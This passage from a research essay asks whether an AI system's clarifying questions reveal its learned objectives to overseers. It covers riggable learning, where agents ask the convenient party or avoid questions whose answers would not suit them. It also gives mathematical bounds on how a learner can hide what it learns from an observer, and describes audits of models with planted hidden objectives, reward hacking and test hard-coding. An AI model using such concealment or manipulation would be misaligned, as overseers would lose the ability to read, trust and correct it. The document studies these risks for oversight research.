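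The question in the first row would look pointless to an overseer, because the agent can predict the mother's answer and would head for the money even if it couldn't ask her. But the agent scores the money at only 4.9 until she says "banker", so it makes a detour to hear her say it.

In the second row, the overseer would see no question. The agent avoids asking because that would replace a 50% chance of 10 with a certain 1. So a system may be silent because it predicts an answer that doesn't suit it, and not only because it is nearly certain, is indifferent or never thought of the question.

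The last two rows are the hardest for an overseer, because in both the agent asks the nearer parent and acts on the answer. This is harmless if the parents always agree, but loses more than half the reward if they might not. The overseer can't distinguish the two situations from the question or from how the agent uses the answer, and so has to know independently whether the father was the right person to ask. For example, if a company's travel assistant can ask either the traveller or the finance department about refunds, a record of its questions should include whom it asked.

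The second agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to tie the objective to something the agent's actions can't change. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. Forging the message gains it nothing if its objective is instead the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

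The remedy requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for overseers, who want to be able to correct a running system.

The remedy also assumes that there is a settled fact about what people want for the questions to uncover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues dispute this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), because people's preferences change and AI systems can change them. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would hate the first one (−100) but come to enjoy the rest (100 each). A system that maximizes the total of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that goes by his initial preferences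 won't convert him, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns those preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for, and found that all of them either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

A question can also change what the user wants. A user who hadn't thought about cancelling may start to worry when an assistant asks whether their plans could change, and then sincerely want the refundable ticket. An overseer who checked the booking against the user's wishes would find that they matched.

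### How much a learner can hide

A system could also choose its questions to influence what an observer concludes from them. Nobody has worked out how far a language model could take this, but mathematicians have studied a simpler version closely. In *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018), a learner looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether the number is at least some value q. An observer knows the learner's strategy and sees the questions but not the answers.

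The fastest strategy is bisection, which halves the remaining range each time, but it reveals the answers to the observer. If the learner asks about 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, the observer knows that the first answer was "yes" and the second "no". After ten questions, the learner has narrowed the number down to an interval 1/1024 wide, and the observer knows it almost as precisely because it must lie close to the last value asked about. If the learner instead worked through a fixed list of 1,023 evenly spaced values, the observer would learn nothing, because no question would depend on an earlier answer.

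Tsitsiklis and colleagues proved how many questions a learner needs between these extremes. Let ε be the width of the interval the learner must narrow the number down to. The observer succeeds by naming an interval of width δ that contains the number, and the learner wants to keep the chance of this to at most 1 in L. The smallest sufficient number of questions, N, then satisfies

max{log₂(1/ε), log₂(δ/ε) + 2L − 4} ≤ N ≤ log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L

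With ε = 1/1024, δ = 1/4 and L = 4, N is between 12 and 16, which is two to six more questions than bisection needs. An observer who picked a quarter of the range blindly would also be right one time in four, so by this measure the extra questions can leave the observer no better off than someone who saw nothing. An overseer would hardly notice them, since even well-meaning people and models ask less efficiently than they could.

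This measure is demanding, however, because the observer must have the required chance of success for every number that the questions leave possible, including very improbable ones. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge that a practical observer could do better by ignoring the improbable numbers. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, proved tighter bounds for both kinds of observer. Under the demanding measure, the same figures still give 12 to 16 questions. If the number is equally likely to be anywhere and the observer only has to succeed more than one time in four on average, the learner needs at least 23 questions to prevent this, and a strategy from the earlier paper does so with 35. Hiding from an observer who can ignore improbable numbers therefore takes between two and four times as many questions as bisection.

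Xu and colleagues also found that such an observer should look at the later questions, which refine a good estimate and which the learner most needs to disguise. Early questions that narrow the number down to a broad range reveal little of value, so the learner can ask them openly. Disguise is easier for a learner with several numbers to find, because the factor L in the formulas becomes L^(1/d) for d numbers. With two numbers and L = 4, the factor for each drops from 4 to 2. A user's wishes have many parts, so a system that learned about all of them might be able to hide what it had found with proportionally fewer extra questions.

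An overseer who runs the software has an advantage over the observer in these proofs, because the overseer can record the software's random numbers or hold them fixed. The strategies that need few questions depend on random choices that the observer can't see, and Tsitsiklis and colleagues didn't know whether a learner could hide with as few questions without them. But the proofs let the observer know the learner's strategy, which no overseer of a language model knows.

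An overseer can usually read the answers too, but can't see how much weight the system gives to each part of an answer. Tsitsiklis and colleagues cover this situation in their third example, in which the party that answers the questions tries to infer the asker's private weights.

Suppose a travel assistant is looking for the best departure time and suggests 8 a.m. The user replies that leaving an hour later would be 2 points better for their sleep but 3 points worse for their work. If the assistant then suggests 9 a.m., it must be giving sleep more than 1.5 times the weight of work, since otherwise it would have tried an earlier flight. If the user has said that work matters more, the assistant is evidently not using the user's weights. But an assistant trying to hide its weights could use the concealing strategies here too, which could make its suggestions much harder to interpret.

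A system has a reason to manage appearances only when it expects to be observed. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one test. The test was part of the pre-release testing behind the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The suspicion can affect what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that this suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but published little about how the choices changed.

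In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The post describes the result as very tentative. The experiment measured cheating, but the same method would work for questions. If an assistant asks for permission more often when the prompt mentions a benchmark, the questions it asks in tests are a poor guide to what it asks in use.

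### Training that rewards reassuring questions

A system's pattern of questions can mislead an overseer even if the system has no information that an overseer exists. If rewards depend on how people react to questions, training will favour questions that get a good reaction, whether or not the answers are useful to the system. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research linking the quality of clarifying questions to users' engagement and satisfaction, so a developer who trains on satisfaction may be unintentionally rewarding questions.

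The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose an honest assistant asks about the user's budget in 60% of bookings, and one on commission asks in 20%. A budget question then raises an observer's probability that the assistant is honest from 50% to 75%. Now suppose reviewers like the question, and training on their ratings multiplies the odds of asking it by 20 for both assistants. The honest one then asks 97% of the time and the other 83%, so the question raises the probability only to 54%. A booking without the question is stronger evidence than before that the assistant is on commission, but such bookings are rare. On average, the observer learns about a third as much from each booking as before (0.04 bits instead of 0.12).

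Developers could lose evidence of an AI's objectives by penalising the questions that point to them. If the assistant on commission asks odd questions about how closely users watch the price, and its developers penalise those questions, training may remove them without changing the assistant's preference for refundable tickets. An overseer who wants to preserve the evidence should therefore use the questions to evaluate the system, but not let that evaluation affect the reward.

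Researchers have seen milder versions of this in the laboratory. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models rewarded by a small language model acting as judge learned to add superfluous clarifying questions, among other tricks. When the researchers tried to correct this with a reward based on length, the models learned new tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained to question patients, warns that such a model could collect reward by repeating safe questions. Early in training, the model's developers instead saw repeated expressions of sympathy, which raised its empathy score but conveyed little information.

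The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained to satisfy a judge of question quality shows the same pressure. It asked 2.9 questions per task, more than twice as many as the version trained on information gain, but helped the agent less on average.

Rewarding information instead of appearance removes this pressure but can create another. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a possible failure called open-question reward hacking, in which a model asks "Could you tell me more?" because long replies greatly change its predictions, whether or not they contain anything the task requires. The paper checks for this by comparing such openers with targeted questions, such as a request for an order number. An overseer could use the same check, because an assistant that always opens with the same general question gives no sign of what information it thinks is missing.

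### Traces of influence

One reply to all this is that such influence can be detected. The answer to an honest question can change what the system does next, but this is often not true of a question asked for effect. The overseer can test this by rerunning the conversation with a different answer. If the assistant asks whether the user is on a tight budget and books the same fare after "yes" as after "no", the answer didn't affect the booking. The question to the mother on the grid is of this kind, since the agent takes the money in any case. A harmless habit or a required approval could also produce a question that changes nothing, so a failed test justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bad intent.

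Armstrong and colleagues identified a stronger sign that a learning process is riggable. Suppose asking the mother carried a penalty of 1, whichever career turned out to be right. The agent would still ask her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet for either career, banker or doctor, asking her leaves it worse off than asking the father. They proved that an agent that maximises its expected reward under an unriggable process never makes such a choice. If a competent agent does make it, its learning process must be riggable. But to recognise such a choice, the overseer has to know which objectives the agent is choosing between, and many riggable processes will never produce so obvious a mistake.

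These tests only work when the agent asks a question, and the agent that expected both parents to say "doctor" didn't ask one. In such cases, the overseer can volunteer the answer. If the assistant changes its booking when told that the trip is certain to go ahead, it had a use for information that it didn't request. It may have avoided the question or not thought of it, but if it keeps failing to ask only when the likely answer is inconvenient, avoidance becomes the better explanation. The agent that asked the convenient parent would also pass the first test, because it acted on the answer. To catch it, the overseer would have to ask the other parent the same question.

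No published study appears to have observed a deployed model choosing its questions to get a convenient answer or to impress an overseer. The nearest evidence concerns advice rather than questions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions and least on public policy. On policy questions posed as hypotheticals, Grok tended to override the user's view, the GPT and Qwen models amplified it, and Claude Sonnet mostly declined to reach a verdict. To test whether a model's questions show the same bias, an experimenter could pair a model whose opinion is known with an undecided user and check whether the considerations the model asks about favour its own side.

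## How reading questions compares with examining the model directly

The fifth premise of query-based inference is that a model's questions add to what an overseer can learn by other methods. An overseer can ask the model about its aims, reconstruct a reward function from its ordinary output, or examine its internal activity. Researchers have tested all three methods on models whose objectives they knew, because they had either planted the objective or had the reward used in training. No published study appears to have tested a model's questions in the same way, so the results of the other methods are the standard that questions would have to meet.

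### Asking for the objective outright

The easiest alternative is to ask the model what it is trying to do, which requires only a chat window. This works on models that haven't been trained to conceal their objectives. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave language models hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, the models often readily admitted to them. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess, and the models then rarely did.

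Pressing a model to be candid can backfire. One of the researchers' tools pushed models' activations towards a pattern associated with honest answers. The models then often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

If a system has an explicit reward function, a person can ask about the function itself. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that has watched a driver stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. Several reward functions fit what it saw. One ignores dogs, and the others reward stopping for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, even a plastic bag. The driver picks a situation and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car replies with the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If dogs contribute too little,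 the driver rejects the explanation. The car then offers explanations from other reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the driver chooses the closest.

That last step is a comparison request whose options are objectives instead of movements, so the driver doesn't have to infer the weights as the dish robot's owner did. The driver also picks the situation. A car that is wrongly certain about dogs would never ask about them, but it can still answer when asked. But the driver has to think of dogs, and the method requires a reward function to explain, which a language model doesn't store in a form that anyone can print out.

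### Reconstructing the objective from ordinary output

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply it to language models trained on human feedback. They collect replies to the same prompts from the trained model and from the model as it was before that training. They assume that training made a reply more likely the more reward it earned:

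reward(reply) = β × log [P_after(reply) / P_before(reply)] + constant

Here β is how strongly training kept the model near its starting point, and the constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

Suppose a travel assistant recommended a refundable ticket in 10% of its replies before training and 40% afterwards, and an ordinary ticket in the rest. Training multiplied the probability of the refundable recommendation by 4 and that of the ordinary one by 2/3. The natural logarithms of these factors differ by 1.79, so training seems to have rewarded the refundable recommendation by 1.79β more than the ordinary one.

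Nobody can list every reply a language model might give, so Beigi and colleagues train a separate network on the simpler task of picking out one reply by the trained model from among several by the earlier version. The network's score for a reply serves as the reconstructed reward. They then break the score down into features and look for those that are unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, meaning replies that earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

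The reconstructed reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. The method flagged hacked replies with more than 90% precision. Models trained on the reconstructed reward did about as well as the originals in head-to-head comparisons.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. In their main test, on small and mid-sized models trained to avoid toxic language, the distribution narrowed with each of five rounds of data. Narrowing alone is weak evidence, because more data can also make an observer confident in the wrong explanation, as happened with Sandholtz and colleagues' simulated clicks. As a better check, Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward they had inferred. Training on the first round's estimate produced repetitive, evasive text that avoided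 toxic words at the expense of making sense. Later estimates reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

The method was less convincing on helpfulness, which is harder to define. The inferred reward scored the trained model's reply above the original model's in about 73% of pairs, and a larger model barely improved on that.

Both methods need the earlier version of the model, which a company that rents a model usually can't get. They also detect only what changed between the two versions. If the travel assistant had already recommended refundable tickets 40% of the time before training, the two probabilities would match and the reconstructed reward would show no preference. The objectives in these tests, such as avoiding toxic language, affected many replies. To find an aim that the model pursues only in rare circumstances, an overseer would have to supply prompts that create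 those circumstances.

A clarifying question is a reply like any other, so researchers could run the same reconstruction on a model's questions alone, then on everything except its questions, and see which result is closer to the true reward.

### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations for one particular thing. Kumaran and colleagues showed that Gemma's internal activity contains information about confidence that its stated confidence lacks. Probes can also detect misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. A question from o3 about input lengths would not have given this kind of warning in METR's programming task.

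The drawback of a probe is that someone has to decide what to look for and usually collect labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid the labelling by using a model's individual neurons as detectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. In one test, the target models had learned their users' gender during training and tailored their replies to it, but denied knowing it when asked. In another, the target hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for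 the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Across three tests of this kind, the oracles beat every earlier internal method, and they matched or beat the best external methods on two of them.

The gender test is close to the problem an overseer wants query-based inference to solve, because the target had learned something about its user and wouldn't disclose it. But its questions might not have revealed it either, since a model that has already learned the user's gender has no reason to ask about it.

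*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into text without posing a question. The method trains two copies of the target model together. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction.

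The researchers used this tool to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then traced the behavior to training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The model answered without asking "Would you prefer that I answer in Russian?", a question that could have revealed the mistake to anyone reading the conversation.

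These translations can be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that aren't in the passage. They are more reliable about general themes than about specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning against the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own activation oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by up to 10%. Because an oracle can invent an answer from cues in the question, they give more weight to unprompted descriptions.

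They give two reasons for preferring these translations to asking the model a follow-up question. A model that rereads the conversation may draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, and it may not answer honestly. Both reasons also favour questions that a model asks while it works, because nobody prompted them and they come from the moment when the model had the doubt, if it had one.

The people who build these tools are cautious about them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line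 of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Lindsey considers it urgent to examine models directly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so an overseer who reads only their output may see less of it. This also applies to a model's questions, which are part of its output. However, a model can't silently work out something that only the user knows, so it has to ask, find the information elsewhere or guess. More capable models may guess well enough to ask less often, which would leave fewer questions to read.

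### Experiments with planted objectives

The best-known planted objective comes from Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A model with this objective does whatever it believes will score highly with reward models, the programs that score replies during training. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a Claude Haiku 3.5 model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

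Three of the four human teams that audited the original model found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Success on this task had depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could succeed without that data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and trained their translation tool only on general text. The auditor found the underlying objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

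The translations helped the auditor see what the odd behaviours had in common, but did not significantly increase the number it found. Only the aim of pleasing a reward model explains why the same assistant puts chocolate in an omelette recipe and avoids telling people to see a doctor. The assistant's questions would probably not have revealed that aim. An assistant that puts chocolate in everything has no need to ask whether the user likes it. An observer might notice the missing question, but it wouldn't point to reward models.

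AuditBench, the set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, covers more cases. They gave a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours by training it either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train it not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

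| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and dictating how the model's reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Each used a variety of prompts written by another language model, and without those prompts they did no better than chat alone.

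Tools that read or changed internal activity helped in some cases. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models trained with the penalty for confessing, they did 3 or 4 points worse than chat. The average success rate was 22% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the confession penalty, and no tool beat chat on those by more than about 2 points.

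Auditors also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests. An interpretability tool identified features related to competitive programming formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The auditor read a direct description of this change but mistook it for sycophancy.

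All these models may be easier to audit than one that developed a bad objective by itself, because narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model and earlier researchers could read the traces it left. External methods can fail too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only external access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

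### A fair comparison

A direct comparison would start with models whose objectives the researchers know. Because "learned objective" can mean either what a model believes users need or the goal it pursues, researchers should train each into the models separately. For example, they could build four kinds of travel assistant. Two would believe that most users need refundable tickets, and two would believe that few do. Within each pair, one would serve the user and the other would try to sell refundable tickets for commission. A reader guessing at random would identify the right combination 25% of the time.

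All the assistants would handle the same bookings, each missing an important fact. In half of the bookings, the user's profile would contain that fact, so researchers could check whether the assistants stop asking when they already have the information. AuditBench's results varied a lot with the training method, so the researchers should plant each combination using at least two training methods.

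Readers would then try to identify the combination from different evidence:

| What the reader sees | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Questions and the user's answers | Conversation logs |
| Bookings made with no chance to ask | Ability to rerun the tasks |
| The assistant's account of its own aims | Chat |
| Translations of its internal activity | Model weights |
| All of these except the questions | Everything above |
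| All of these, including the questions | Everything above |

The most direct way to test the fifth premise is to check whether the questions help a reader who already has everything else. If they don't, they wouldn't add information, but they could still be worth reading because reading them takes little effort.

Some combinations of beliefs and objectives would be hard to tell apart using only one kind of evidence. An honest assistant that thinks most users need refundable tickets will buy them by default, and so will an assistant on commission that thinks few users need them. Both might ask whether the trip could fall through, and they would differ only in what they book after hearing that it won't, so a reader would need the question, the answer and the booking together. But the profiles that already say whether the trip could fall through would reveal the same difference without any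 question. The researchers might find that giving a model information and watching what it does is a better test than waiting for it to ask.

The readers should report a probability for each combination, so that overconfidence lowers their score. One suitable score is log₂(p / 0.25), where p is the probability given to the true combination. A reader who gives the true combination 70% gains 1.5 bits over guessing, while one who gives it 5% loses 2.3 bits.

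The test also needs a condition in which the questions contain no information. The researchers could train all the assistants to ask the same three questions before every booking, or give readers questions from a different assistant than the one they are judging. Readers should then leave every combination at 25% and score zero. Many probably wouldn't, since Aguirre and colleagues' participants readily assumed that a speaker was asking about something he had no reason to ask about. It would be dangerous to rely on a reader who scores well on real questions but is just as confident about uninformative ones.

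The comparison has to account for effort as well as access. Each reader could have the same budget, such as the 25,000 tokens that AuditBench gave its auditor. The computing used to build a tool should be counted separately, since an overseer can use the tool for many audits. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on one high-end graphics chip to train an oracle for a large Llama model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool took a day and a half on 16 such chips for a smaller model. Reading questions needs no special tool, but a little engineering can matter a lot, as the helper that lifted AuditBench's text-continuation tool to 58% shows. Every kind of evidence should get a similar amount of engineering, tried out on models that don't appear in the final test.

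The number of models matters more than the number of readings, because 16 audits of one model all share whatever is peculiar to it. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 160 separately trained models to tell an accuracy of 35% from the 25% expected by chance. That is nearly three times as many as AuditBench has, but researchers could limit the expense by training small add-on modules, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They should also train some models to ask reassuring questions, because a method that works only on models that aren't trying to hide anything has the same weakness as asking for a confession.

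### Where questions could help

The clearest advantage of reading questions is that it requires less access to the model. An airline that rents a model from a developer has the logs of its own customers' conversations, but not the model's weights, an earlier version or the training data. It may not even be able to have the model continue raw text, which was AuditBench's best tool. The logs also contain the bookings, so the airline would still have to find out whether the questions provide any information that the bookings don't.

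Questions can also come before the model acts. Reconstructing a reward function takes a large collection of finished replies, whereas a model may ask about the user's budget while the overseer can still stop the booking. This advantage is limited because, in the simulated office tasks, the models that asked anything were, on average, well into the work before their first question. A probe can also run while the model works, whether or not the model asks anything.

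A more promising use of the questions is to show an overseer where to look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it translates, so translating a whole transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An agent's session could easily run to 100,000 tokens, and translating all of it would produce 50 million tokens. If the agent asked five questions and the overseer translated 20 activations around each one, the tool would produce only 50,000 tokens. Random sampling is a poor substitute. In one safety test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each long response and often missed the short passage in which the model wrote that it was being tested.

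The start of the model's turn is a sensible place to begin translating activations, because in the audit of the chocolate-loving model, references to reward models appeared most often there, before the model had written anything. An overseer could translate the activations just before a question and check whether the translation mentioned the user's plans or an airline's commission. Nobody has tried this, and the translation could be wrong too. But the question and the translation would probably be wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either alone.

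Questions might also suggest hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors could check an idea about a model fairly easily but struggled to think of the right one. An assistant that keeps asking how closely users watch the price gives an auditor something specific to investigate. One AuditBench result suggests that such hints can help. A model with a hidden bias gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Auditors using chat alone rarely noticed. When they had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditors found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained. The messages revealed which facts about a user affected the model's behavior, although they weren't questions to a person.

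### Where questions add nothing

When an AI is an explicit active learner, an overseer with access to its code can read its belief and reward function directly. Its questions give that overseer only a less accurate version of the same information. They are still useful to the owner of a household robot, who won't read its code.

Questions also add nothing when the system's actions already show what objective it has learned, as when an assistant buys a refundable ticket for a trip it knows will go ahead.

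Reading questions falls furthest short of examining the model directly when the model's aim doesn't depend on anything the user could tell it. Only about four of AuditBench's 14 behaviours seem likely to produce a distinctive question. A model that favours Anthropic's researchers might ask where the user works. One that withholds information from people who might harm animals might ask what the information is for, one that hides messages in training data might ask how the user will use its output, and one that tries to make users attached to it might ask about their personal lives. The other ten include flattering the user, inventing citations, growing steadily more peppy and hard-coding the answers to tests. A model needs no information from the user for any of these, so an overseer could read every question it asked and find nothing unusual.
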